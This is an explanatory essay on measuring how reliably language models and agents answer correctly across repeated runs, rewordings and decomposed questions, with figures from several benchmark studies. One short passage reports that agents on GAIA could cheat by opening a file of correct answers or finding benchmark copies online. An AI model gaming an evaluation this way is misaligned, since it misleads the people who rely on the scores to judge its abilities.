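Refusals can also decide a close comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer wrong answers than Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it declined to answer 1.6% of the time, and its family pass^4 was 63.0% against Sonnet's 67.6%. Counting refusals, answers cut off by the length limit and technical errors as correct would raise the scores to 67.4% and 70.0%. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures, on the grounds that a model shouldn't refuse harmless questions. That is reasonable for an unattended system, but a refusal matters less where a person can take over, because they will see the refusal and might not notice a wrong answer.

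*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), an earlier and smaller test, produced a similar near-tie. It put 100 commonsense questions to eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic. One is whether to walk or drive to a rental agency across the street to return a car. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 74.3% accurate and answered 58 questions correctly on every run. GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning was 74.0% accurate and answered 64 correctly on every run. A difference of six questions is too small to rank the two models with any confidence. Tang describes the measure as ten correct runs out of ten, but the published totals of 300 answers per model correspond to three runs per question, a much easier standard. BrainBench also has no human baseline, so the claim that people would find its questions trivial is untested.

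### What longer reasoning changes

Many current models let the user choose how much reasoning they do before answering. Kelly and colleagues ran each of their 18 models at a low setting as well as its highest. In most cases, the extra reasoning raised repeated correctness much more than it raised the chance of solving a question at least once:

| Model | Accuracy, low → highest | pass@4, low → highest | Family pass^4, low → highest |
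|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.9% → 97.8% | 97.9% → 97.9% | 74.3% → 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 90.9% → 95.6% | 95.6% → 97.0% | 63.1% → 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79.3% → 91.7% | 86.4% → 94.5% | 35.3% → 67.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% → 96.8% | 97.9% → 98.0% | 80.9% → 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.9% → 96.8% | 97.6% → 97.9% | 86.8% → 85.8% |

GPT-6.2 Astra is the clearest case. Its pass@4 is 97.9% at both settings, so longer reasoning helped it solve almost no new questions. Instead, it more reliably solved questions that it had previously got right only some of the time. This took a modest amount of extra reasoning, with the average rising from 14 tokens per answer to 204. Claude Sonnet 5.5 became more consistent and also solved more new questions, raising its pass@4 by 8 points.

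The benefit of more reasoning depends heavily on the type of question. It raised GPT-6.2 Astra's family pass^4 on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 57.2% to 98.3%. Gemini 4 Carbon gained 42 points on those tasks but only 3 on vision tasks. A model that writes out the letters of a word one by one can catch a mistake in its working, but if it has misread a picture, further steps will build on the same error. Averaged over the 18 models, the gain was 28.5 points for prompts with strict constraints and 1.9 points for counting objects.

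More reasoning does not always improve results. Gemini 4 Neon did no better at its highest reasoning setting than at its low one, although it used about 12 times as many reasoning tokens. The setting can also reverse a ranking. GPT-6.2 Astra is 9 points ahead of GPT-6 Astra at the highest setting but 6.6 points behind at the low one. Anyone choosing between them should test them at the setting they intend to use.

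The gains in BrainBench were smaller. Extended reasoning raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy by 3 points and the number of questions it always answered correctly from 71 to 74. GPT-5.4's accuracy also rose by about 3 points, but the number of questions it always answered correctly rose only from 63 to 64. On questions about everyday physics, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 26.7 points with extended reasoning, which Tang interprets as overthinking. That category has five questions, each run three times, so the drop is four answers out of 15, which is weak evidence for a general effect.

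### Repeating whole tasks with agents

Agents have to get many steps right in each run. On τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, a GPT-4o agent completed about 61% of retail requests on one attempt in 2024. Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that a newer agent using GPT-5.5 completes 79.5% of requests in a corrected set of airline tasks. The tasks differ, so the two figures are only a rough measure of progress.

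The Princeton result comes from a study by Rabanser and colleagues. Its latest version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up from 14 in the February 2026 preprint. The researchers gave each agent 165 GAIA tasks, which involve web searches and files, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it.

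Their four dimensions of reliability break down into twelve measures. For consistency, they compare repeated runs by outcome, types of action, order of actions and resources used. To measure robustness, they introduce tool failures, changed data formats or reworded instructions, and divide the resulting accuracy by the normal accuracy. The predictability measures include whether the agent is more confident when it is right, and the safety measures include how often it breaks rules. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately so that a good average can't hide a rare but serious failure.

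#### A measure that tries to leave accuracy out

Outcome consistency is the measure closest to repeated correctness. It averages (2p̂ − 1)² over tasks, where p̂ is the share of a task's runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two.

The preprint used a faulty formula. It divided one estimate of the variance by another that was always smaller when results were mixed, and subtracted the ratio from 1. With five runs, the ratio was 1.25 for any mixed result, so the score came out at −0.25 and the software raised it to 0. An agent that succeeded four times out of five therefore got the same score as one that succeeded twice. Readers noticed the mistake, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a website with the current results, explains the correction. The range of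 30% to 75% that Rabanser and colleagues gave in their blog post predates the correction. The agents' scores on the tracker, averaged over the two benchmarks, are now between 0.55 and 0.87.

The formula treats success and failure alike, but the score still depends on accuracy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of runs of every task can't score below 0.64, while one that succeeds on 50% of runs of every task scores 0. Very low accuracy also raises the score. The least accurate agent on the tracker completes only 16.7% of tasks, but its outcome consistency of 0.80 is the fifth highest of the 15 agents, mostly because it keeps failing.

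Comparisons are more useful between agents of equal accuracy. The tracker includes two agents that complete 50.3% and 49.9% of tasks, with outcome consistency scores of 0.55 and 0.67. At this accuracy, a difference of four points in outcome consistency corresponds to only one point of pass^2, so the scores imply that the agents would succeed twice in a row on roughly 39% and 42% of tasks. A buyer who saw only the consistency scores would probably overestimate the second agent's advantage.

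#### Newer and larger models

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only slightly. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA, where, according to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Consistency also varied with the type of task. On Princeton University's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5, the model's overall consistency is 0.84 on τ-bench and 0.61 on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools leaves fewer ways to go wrong than GAIA's open-ended searches.

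The latest version also removes two ways of cheating on GAIA. The agent had been able to open a file containing the correct answers, and in many cases it found copies of the benchmark online.

Larger models were generally better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller models were often equally consistent or more so. The researchers explain this by suggesting that a larger model knows more ways to approach a task, and so varies more between runs. The formula may also contribute, because a small model that always fails the hard tasks gets a perfect consistency score on them, while a larger model that solves them half the time gets zero. Rabanser and colleagues give a similar explanation for why some agents were more consistent on GAIA's harder tasks. The size result is therefore not good evidence that a small model will repeat its correct answers more dependably. Pass^k would settle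 the question, because it gives no credit for repeated failure.

#### Reasons for doubt

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability lags behind capability and will hold back the use of agents, but they list three reasons this could be wrong. Their choice of measures was partly subjective. They chose the measures before running the experiments so that they could not pick ones to suit the result, but other measures might have shown faster progress. They also used only two benchmarks, and only one set of agent software for each.

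Accuracy might also rise so high that the nature of the remaining failures no longer matters. A system that is always right is also perfectly consistent. The paper argues that unattended, high-stakes work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and that agents based on language models are probably not on course to reach it. This threshold is a judgement, and would be lower where mistakes do little harm or a person reviews the output.

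Finally, reliability could be improving fast, even if more slowly than accuracy. If the current trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach 100% reliability in about three years. The researchers don't expect this, because they think going from 90% to 99% will be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%.

Results from newer models give some support to a more optimistic view, at least for short questions. On Humanity's First Exam, family pass^4 rose from 54.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. These results are compatible with the Princeton study, whose newest models are older than these and whose measures deliberately exclude improvements that come from accuracy. But a user who needs correct answers every time benefits whether the improvement comes from higher accuracy or steadier behaviour.

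## Rewording the question

Humanity's First Exam and BrainBench send each model the same prompt several times, but users phrase the same request in many ways. To measure how well correct answers survive rewording, testers need several wordings of each item that mean the same thing. Faghih and colleagues built such a test set from six existing benchmarks and published results for more than 20 models in October 2026. On such a test set, an item's success rate is the probability of a correct answer on a random wording, rather than on a random run.

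### Building a set of equivalent wordings

Faghih and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, write the candidate wordings. They always told it to keep the meaning. Sometimes they asked it to change the structure, such as by reordering the clauses or switching between active and passive voice. Other times they asked for a tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive.

Each candidate then had to pass three checks:

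- It could not be a near-copy. The researchers counted the words it shared with the original, divided by the length of the shorter text, and discarded it if the result was above 0.8.
- Two other models, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, had to agree that it asked the same thing, made the same assumptions and had the same answer.
- A smaller model trained to recognise entailment, meaning that one text follows from another, had to find that each wording followed from the other. This is meant to catch candidates that drop or add a condition.

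The researchers kept only items with at least five valid wordings, which left between 106 and 902 items per benchmark, with a median of 7 to 10 wordings per item.

Five people then judged 1,072 pairs of wordings from three of the benchmarks, and their verdicts matched the automatic checks on 96.9% to 98.0% of pairs. An error rate of 2% or 3% hardly affects average accuracy. It has more effect on the reliable share, which is the share of items a model answers correctly under every wording tested, because one faulty wording can make the model fail an item. If 2.3% of rewordings changed the meaning, and these errors were spread at random, about 13% of items with six rewordings would contain at least one. Some of those errors would leave the answer unchanged, and every model receives the same wordings, so the errors affect comparisons between models less than the absolute figures.

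*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, shows the effect of looser checks. GPT-4.1-mini both wrote the rewordings and judged them, and people agreed with its verdicts on only 92.4% of pairs from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Requiring GPT-5 to agree as well raised the figure to about 97.7%. The researchers report that their conclusions stayed the same after this change, which is true for the weaker models. For LLaMA-3 8B, the result on the original wording differed from the majority result on 13.7% of items before the change and 13.1% after it. But for GPT-4.1-mini, that rate fell by about half, from 2.7% to 1.4%. When a model makes few mistakes, faulty test questions can account for a large part of its apparent instability.

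### What one wording hides

The October study tested 18 to 21 models on each benchmark, with greedy decoding and without extended reasoning. The figures below are medians over the models:

| Benchmark | Task | Accuracy | Correct under every wording | Correct under at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Hard factual questions | 2.9% | 0.5% | 6.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 49.3% | 18.5% | 76.6% |
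| MMLU | Multiple-choice exam questions | 70.6% | 46.1% | 87.2% |
| BFCL | Calling software tools | 74.2% | 58.2% | 84.1% |
| MATH-500 | Competition mathematics | 84.0% | 68.9% | 93.4% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 93.8% | 77.8% | 97.8% |

Accuracy on the benchmark's own wording must lie between the values in the last two columns, because that wording is one of those tested. The median model answered correctly under some wordings and wrongly under others for 55% of the items on TruthfulQA and about 20% on GSM8K.

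These percentages depend on the number of wordings, which differs between benchmarks. The reliable share is therefore useful for comparing models on the same wordings, but much less useful for comparing benchmarks.

The result on a benchmark's original wording can also give the wrong impression of whether a model can answer a particular item. For the median model, that result disagreed with the result on most wordings for 15.3% of TruthfulQA items and 11.3% of MMLU items. Some of these items were right on the original wording and wrong on most wordings, and others were the reverse. Of the GSM8K items the median model failed on the original wording, it solved 64% under at least one other wording and 28% under most wordings. Someone who reads through a model's mistakes to learn what it can't do will therefore be looking at many questions it usually gets right.

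### Models with similar accuracy

On GSM8K, four models with accuracies within 2.8 points of each other solved almost the same share of items under at least one wording, but the shares they solved reliably differed by up to 11.1 points (95% confidence interval 8.6 to 13.7).

To see how common this is, Faghih and colleagues took every pair of models within 3 points of accuracy on the same benchmark. They left out SimpleQA, where most models get almost nothing right. This gave 164 pairs:

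- The median difference was 1.4 points in accuracy and 3.8 points in reliable share.
- In 143 pairs (87%), the models differed more in reliable share than in accuracy.
- In 40 pairs (24%), the more accurate model had the smaller reliable share. In 16 of these, the difference in reliable share was statistically significant.

The 87% is less striking than it sounds, because the researchers chose pairs with small differences in accuracy, and almost any other measure would tend to differ more. The 24% is more useful to a buyer because it shows how often the more accurate model in a near-tie is the less reliable one. Chance alone doesn't explain these cases. If no two models truly differed in reliable share, about four pairs would show a significant difference against the more accurate model, but 16 did. This comparison is rough because many pairs share a model and so are not independent.

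The researchers also compared 118 pairs of models whose mean success rates over all wordings were within 2 points. In 62 pairs (53%), one model was ahead on Access@5, the chance that at least one of five wordings succeeds, while the other was ahead on Reliable@5, the chance that all five do. Many such reversals are expected because the two measures trade off against each other at equal accuracy. Most were also small, with only 11 pairs differing by more than 2 points on both measures. In eight of those 11, both differences were significant.

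The largest involved two versions of a small Meta model, LLaMA-3 8B and its successor LLaMA-3.1 8B. Their mean success rates on MMLU were within 0.1 points, but the older model was 10.0 points ahead on Reliable@5 and 9.3 points behind on Access@5. The update left average performance on MMLU almost unchanged but made correct answers less dependable.

Differences like these barely affect the ranking of the whole field. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones, was 0.83 to 0.93 between accuracy and reliable share, depending on the benchmark. If there are no ties, the two measures put more than nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. Lunardi and colleagues had also found in 2025 that rewording leaves broad rankings largely intact. Rewording the questions is therefore mostly useful for choosing between models with similar accuracy, and adds little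 when a buyer is comparing a strong model with a weak one.

### Separating wording from chance

A model might answer two wordings of a question differently only because its answers vary from run to run, even when the wording stays the same. To check this, Faghih and colleagues gave four models seven wordings of each question, using 150 questions from SimpleQA, 102 from TruthfulQA and 150 from GSM8K. Each model answered every wording five times at temperature 0.7. The researchers then compared the probability that two answers to the same wording differ in correctness with the probability that two answers to different wordings differ in correctness.

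Models contradicted themselves more often across different wordings of a question than within the same wording in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On TruthfulQA, for example, Qwen-3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, contradicted itself in 6.6% of comparisons between answers to the same wording and 17.2% of comparisons between answers to different wordings. The exception was LLaMA-3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where it answers only about 1% of items correctly, so there was little to vary.

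Wording can affect the results of repeated attempts because a model can consistently answer a question correctly in one wording and consistently fail it in another. Suppose a model always answers an item correctly under four of seven wordings and always fails under the other three. If a tester picks one wording at random and runs it five times, the model gets all five right with probability 4/7, or 57%, and otherwise gets all five wrong. If the tester uses five different wordings instead, the model always gets at least one right but never all five.

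The measured effect was smaller but in the same direction. Spreading five attempts over five wordings raised the chance of at least one success by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance of five successes by 0.5 to 11.3 points. Pass^k scores based on one repeated prompt, such as those from Humanity's First Exam, therefore probably overstate how dependable a model is for people who each phrase the question differently.

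The same pattern held under greedy decoding. When the researchers repeated greedy runs of the same wording, correctness changed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, compared with up to 16.4% between wordings. When they reran the whole GSM8K set with four model configurations, only 1.2% to 2.3% of individual results changed, but the estimated success rate changed for 5.5% to 11.6% of items because each item has several wordings. Some of the variation in the main results is therefore noise from the servers.

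### Gains and losses that cancel out

Average accuracy can stay the same while individual results change substantially, because gains on some items offset losses on others. In the July paper, which tested rewording on 13 models and four benchmarks, average accuracy over all wordings was usually within 5 points of accuracy on the original wording. On 144 items from MATH-500, GPT-4o scored 79.2% on the original wording and also 79.2% when the researchers took the majority result over all wordings. The published rates imply that seven items changed from correct to incorrect and seven others from incorrect to correct.

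In their most quoted figure, Faghih and colleagues report that up to 23% of questions receive a different label after rewording, even when accuracy does not change at all. The 23% comes from Qwen-3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, where answers are labelled correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to the paper's tables, only about 11% of the items moved into or out of "correct". The other relabelled items moved between incorrect and not attempted, which matters to a user but isn't a change in correctness.

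The July study is also relevant to the common suspicion that models do well on benchmarks because they saw the questions during training. All 13 models scored 3 to 6 points lower on average across the GSM8K wordings than on the original, which is what memorisation would produce. But Faghih and colleagues respond that models often fail the original and succeed on a rewording, which memorisation can't explain. Faulty rewordings probably also explain part of the drop. In the October data, which passed stricter checks, the drop was only about 2 points for the models used in the size comparisons.

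The October study applied the same item-by-item comparison to changes in the models themselves. It covers 119 cases in which a developer or user might switch to a larger model, turn on extended reasoning, or change the prompt. Some of the averages are:

| Change | Benchmark | Accuracy | Reliable share | Items with a higher / lower success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model | GSM8K | 88.0% → 94.6% | 67.7% → 81.0% | 24% / 5% |
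| Qwen3 thinking mode | GSM8K | 89.6% → 92.9% | 70.5% → 78.3% | 20% / 7% |
| Qwen3 thinking mode | MMLU | 70.1% → 67.1% | 51.6% → 40.6% | 25% / 32% |
| Prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning | TruthfulQA | 44.4% → 45.1% | 27.0% → 27.9% | 21% / 20% |
| Automatic prompt optimisation | GSM8K | 92.2% → 89.6% | 60.0% → 57.0% | 11% / 18% |

The step-by-step prompt changed overall accuracy by less than a point, but changed the success rate on about 41% of items. A user who switched to it would find that the model now failed some questions it used to answer correctly.

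Thinking mode, in which the Qwen3 models reason at length before answering, had opposite effects on the two benchmarks. On GSM8K, it raised the reliable share more than accuracy at all six model sizes. On MMLU, it lowered average accuracy by 3 points and the reliable share by 10.9 points, even though the share of items answered correctly under at least one wording rose from 86.3% to 89.5%.

The averages also hide differences between sizes. Qwen3-8B gained 6.2 points of accuracy on MMLU but lost 4.4 points of reliable share, while Qwen3-32B lost 7.1 points of accuracy and 23.2 of reliable share. Faghih and colleagues don't establish why thinking mode has this effect on MMLU. They also measured run-to-run noise on the full item set only for GSM8K, so some of the changes on MMLU may be noise. But noise probably doesn't explain the overall result, because the change in accuracy was more favorable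 than the change in reliable share at all six sizes.

This partly contradicts the July study, which found that thinking mode made Qwen3 models more accurate and more consistent. That study averaged over four benchmarks, none of them MMLU. It also compared somewhat different sets of items with thinking on and off, because it dropped items whose labels the graders could not agree on.

The July researchers also tried to use the answers that a model can reach only under some wordings. They asked seven models to rephrase each SimpleQA question several times before answering it. Six gave more correct answers, but for five of those six, wrong answers rose much more. GPT-3.5-turbo went from 9.2% correct and 39.5% wrong to 12.3% correct and 68.2% wrong, mainly because it declined to answer less often. The sixth, GPT-4.1, went from 39.4% to 41.8% correct with almost no change in wrong answers.

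### Variation that comes from the scoring

Some researchers think earlier studies greatly exaggerated models' sensitivity to wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates per benchmark. The templates varied the instructions and layout around a question but mostly left the question itself unchanged. The researchers scored the answers in two ways. The traditional method for multiple-choice questions ignores what the model writes and selects the option to which the model assigns the highest probability. In the other method, the model replied freely and a second model compared its reply with the answer key.

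The scoring method made a large difference on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under traditional scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The average correlation between the rankings from different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, although those rankings contain only four models. On MATH, where the traditional scorer already recognises equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similar results.

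Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) explain one source of the problem in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* The probability a model assigns to an answer depends on the exact words as well as the meaning. In one example, models preferred the phrase "Streak test" to a description of the same procedure, dragging a mineral across a tile. A model can therefore lose a mark because the benchmark's author chose an unfamiliar phrase.

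To measure the effect, Janeiro and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same material in different words. One model learned from English text, and another from the same text translated into Spanish and back. On a set of easy science questions, the first scored 72.3% and the second 70.0%. The researchers then gave every answer option several phrasings and scored each option by its most probable phrasing. The results became 70.4% and 70.3%. A two-point lead on this type of benchmark can therefore come entirely from the choice of words.

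ParaEval deliberately gives a model credit if it knows the answer in any phrasing. This is appropriate for measuring knowledge, but it hides some of the inconsistency a user might want to know about. ParaEval also rewords only the answer options, so it can't show whether a model can handle a reworded question.

These criticisms apply less to Faghih and colleagues, who graded the models' actual replies. They used a symbolic checker for mathematics, several model judges for factual questions, and a program that extracts the chosen option for MMLU. They also kept the instructions fixed and changed only the question, so a new answer format could not cause scoring errors. Grading errors can still vary from one wording to the next, but a scorer that fails on a whole template can't explain their results.

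The two sides also disagree less than they appear to. Hua and colleagues mostly measured average accuracy, which Faghih and colleagues also found to be stable. When Hua and colleagues had people grade the answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it was the same for only 52%. Hua and colleagues treat this as evidence of stability, but it also means that 27% of all the questions were right under some templates and wrong under others, which is within the range that Faghih and colleagues report.

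### Newer models

Most of the models in the October study are small or old by the standards of late 2026. They include GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The newest is GPT-5.4-Mini. The study includes none of the leading models from Humanity's First Exam. It therefore shows that models with nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in consistency, but not how much today's best models differ. The differences should be smaller where accuracy is close to 100%.

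*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim et al., 2026) tested two stronger models on six multiple-choice benchmarks, using three methods of rewording and recording the largest drop in accuracy from any of them. This drop averaged 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Typing errors, split words and similar damage caused larger drops, of 6.5 and 9.3 points. The effect of rewording may have been small partly because a language model wrote the new versions and may have made the questions easier for other models to read.

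Romanou and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in correctness occurs within items, between versions of the same question. This share is 1 minus the intraclass correlation, with altered prompts in place of repeated runs. It was more than a quarter for the two commercial models and roughly half for most of the open ones. These figures are upper limits on the effect of the changes, because the researchers ran each version only once and could not separate that effect from run-to-run noise. The changes included typing errors and stray punctuation as well as rewording.

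Two smaller studies suggest that stronger models are more stable. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, altered 100 school mathematics problems and found that the stronger models among the four tested handled rewording, noise and changes of format well. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 mechanical distortions to competition mathematics problems. Most leading models were largely unaffected, while the average accuracy of open models fell by up to 54%. Distorted text is a harsher test than natural rewording. Neither study reports how often a model answers every version of a problem correctly.

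A buyer could measure this for current models without a large budget. Faghih and colleagues simulated a test that uses two wordings for half of the items, and so needs only as many answers as one ordinary run of the benchmark. On the four benchmarks with at least 600 items, its estimates of the chances of one and two successes were almost always within 5 points of the full result. That is precise enough to identify a model whose correct answers depend heavily on wording, but not to separate most near-tied pairs, whose median difference in reliable share was only 3.8 points. Separating those pairs takes more items, more wordings, or both.

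## Splitting a question into its parts

Besides rewording a question, a tester can break it into simpler ones and check whether the model's answers are consistent. *Operadic consistency* (Bottman, Liu and Richardson, 2026) uses the example "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?" A tester can ask this directly, or ask when the war ended, who was president then, and who that president's wife was, inserting each answer into the next question. The three simpler questions are a decomposition of the original question, meaning that their combined answers answer it. A model that knows the facts and can combine them should give the same name both ways.

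A tester can compare a model's direct answer to a question with the answer that its answers to the parts lead to, even without an answer key. If there is a key, the tester can also mark the whole question and the parts separately.

### Four possible outcomes

*SQuINTing at VQA Models* (Selvaraju, Tendulkar and colleagues, 2020) splits questions about photographs into sub-questions. One main question asks whether a banana is ripe enough to eat, and one of its sub-questions asks whether the bananas are mostly green or yellow. Crowd workers wrote about three sub-questions for each main question. To check that the sub-questions gave enough information to answer the main questions, the researchers showed other workers the sub-questions and their answers, but not the photograph. A majority of the workers answered correctly on 89.3% of the main questions, compared with 52% when they saw neither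 the photograph nor the sub-questions.

The researchers then tested Pythia, a leading model from 2018, on pairs of one main question and one of its sub-questions:

| Main question | Sub-question | Share of pairs | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50.1% | Sound reasoning, although the model may not have used the part |
| Right | Wrong | 19.7% | A shortcut, a lucky guess, or another valid route |
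| Wrong | Right | 17.4% | A failure to draw the conclusion, or a mistake about another part |
| Wrong | Wrong | 12.8% | Misreading the photograph, with or without faulty reasoning |

When a model answers a sub-question correctly but gets the main question wrong, Selvaraju and colleagues treat this as a clear reasoning failure, because the sub-questions contain enough information to answer the main one. But each pair includes only one sub-question, so the model may have got a different one wrong.

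They also report that Pythia was inconsistent in 28% of the cases where it answered the main question correctly. For comparison, the figure would have been about 33% if its answers to main questions and sub-questions had been unrelated, because Pythia got about 33% of all sub-questions wrong. The answers were therefore related, but only weakly.

The paper's training method, SQuINT, trains a model to use the same regions of a photograph for a main question and its sub-questions. It raised the share of correct main answers with a correct sub-answer from 71.7% to 76.8%, while accuracy on the main questions barely changed, from 69.6% to 69.9%. This apparent gain in reliability probably came from the model learning the usual answers to sub-questions, rather than a closer link between them and the main question. Accuracy on sub-questions also rose when the main answer was wrong, from 58% to 65%.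 On a balanced set of sub-questions, designed so that guessing common answers would not help, consistency was 75.7% before the training and 75.8% after.

### Knowing the parts but failing the whole

In 2022, Press and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-3 models often failed questions that required two facts, even when they could give each fact separately. They used the term "compositionality gap" for the share of questions that a model gets wrong among those whose parts it gets right.

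The gap has since shrunk, but it remains. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, tested models on tasks such as giving the birth year of a book's author. The gap was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model and 39% for the largest, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. Reasoning before answering made a larger difference. OpenAI's o4-mini, which reasons first, had a gap of 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, which doesn't.

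More recent models still struggle when they have to answer immediately. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a blog post from January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of questions that combined two facts and 34% of those that combined three. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 31% and 7%. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with reasoning turned off. The models knew every fact they needed, but correctly combined two from memory 37% to 64% of the time. When the prompt supplied the facts, they succeeded at least 94% of the time with chains of up to three facts. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from recalling one fact and using it to find the next.

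A correct answer to a part can also be luck. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted a wrong answer to the whole question as a failure to combine facts only if the model had given each fact correctly under several wordings and answered each sub-question correctly on its own. The check on wordings removed 15% to 44% of the cases that would have passed on the sub-questions alone.

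Three of the models tested knew the facts about equally well, giving stable answers for 87.7%, 88.0% and 89.9% of them. On questions that combined two facts, Qwen3-8B failed 0 of 17 cases that passed the checks, DeepHermes-3 failed 9 of 19, and Qwen2.5-7B failed 3 of 25. These samples are very small, but the gap between Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3 is unlikely to be chance. Models that score about the same on simple facts can therefore differ widely in whether they can combine them. Letting the models reason first cut the failures to between a third and a fifth.

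### Operadic consistency

Bottman and colleagues turned the comparison between whole and parts into a score, operadic consistency, that needs no answer key. It is named after operads, mathematical structures that describe operations with several inputs and one output, and how one operation's output can become another's input. *Operads for compositional reasoning in LLMs* (Bottman and Richardson, 2026) applies them to questions with blanks. For example, inserting "When did World War 2 end?" into "Who was President at –?" produces a longer question. A model is operadically consistent on a decomposition if its direct answer to the longer question agrees with the answer it reaches by answering the parts in turn.

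The experiments use only decompositions with two steps, and each item takes three calls to the model:

1. Ask the full item.
2. Ask the first part.
3. Insert the model's answer into the second part and ask that.

The score compares the answers from calls 1 and 3, and runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for full agreement. Depending on the benchmark, the researchers measured agreement by shared words, by matching yes or no, or by equal numbers. They treated a score of at least 0.5 as consistent. The paper includes four examples from Llama 3.3 70B:

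| Question (paraphrased) | Direct answer | Answer to first part | Answer through the parts | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which harbour contains the island where *Ninja Warrior* filmed in Australia? | Sydney Harbour | Cockatoo Island | Sydney Harbour | Sydney Harbour |
| How many can play the game based on the show that includes "Steven the Sword Fighter"? | Four characters | Sixteenth episode | No multiplayer | Seven |
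| Where does the most rain fall in the state that is home to Sandy High School? | Coastal mountains | Oregon | Coastal mountains | The Coast Range |
| To which mythology does Eutychides's birthplace belong? | Greek mythology | Sicyon | Corinthia | Greek mythology |

The score gives the right signal for the first two questions. The answers to the *Ninja Warrior* question agree and are correct, while the answers to the game question disagree and are both wrong. On the rainfall question, the model gives the same overly general answer twice, so the score misses the error. On the Eutychides question, the direct answer is correct, but the score flags it.

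#### Twelve models on four benchmarks

The main experiment covered twelve models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, none of which reasoned at length before answering. Each benchmark supplied 403 to 625 questions, with decompositions written in advance. Bottman and colleagues also tested a common alternative, answer agreement over ten sampled runs with written reasoning. The table gives the correlation of each measure with accuracy across the twelve models:

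| Benchmark | Operadic consistency | Agreement among ten sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| MuSiQue | 0.94 | 0.43 |
| StrategyQA | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| DROP | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The two measures predict accuracy equally well on HotpotQA and DROP, but agreement among sampled answers predicts it poorly on the other two datasets. Bottman and colleagues point out that a model that is confidently wrong repeats its answer as consistently as one that is confidently right. Asking for the parts of the question makes the model approach it differently, so it may not make the same mistake.

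The strength of the correlation depends on how the researchers compared answers. On DROP, where most answers are numbers, they counted "two" and "2" as equal. Under the benchmark's own stricter scoring, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.37, which is not statistically significant with twelve models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the answers, the correlations were 0.97, 0.88, 0.69 and 0.72, in the order of the table. The relationship is real but less uniform than the main results suggest.

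#### Which answers are likely to be wrong

A consistency score can also help find individual wrong answers. Bottman and colleagues compared answers that were alike on two measures of variation among samples. Among these, the odds of being correct were higher for an answer with full operadic consistency than for one with none, by a factor of about 3 on DROP and about 9 on MuSiQue.

To measure the practical benefit, the paper ranks answers by how likely they are to be correct, then calculates the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one. Adding operadic consistency to the agreement among three sampled answers raised this chance by 9 to 16 percentage points. The paper calls this an equal-cost comparison because each method takes three calls, but using both takes six. A fairer test would compare the combination with agreement among six samples. Adding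 operadic consistency to the agreement among ten samples also improved the ranking on every benchmark, though by smaller margins and again with three extra calls.

Operadic consistency is not always the best single measure. On DROP, agreement among ten short answers, given without any written reasoning, predicted correctness better.

#### Five thinking models

For thinking models, the tester can take the sub-questions from the model's own chain of reasoning. Bottman and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B to extract a first sub-question and a follow-up from each chain, and discarded the 5% to 15% of chains that had no clear two-step structure. They tested DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.1, Cogito v2.1, Kimi-K2.6 and MiniMax-M2.7 on about 94 questions per benchmark for each model, and replaced HotpotQA with GSM8K.

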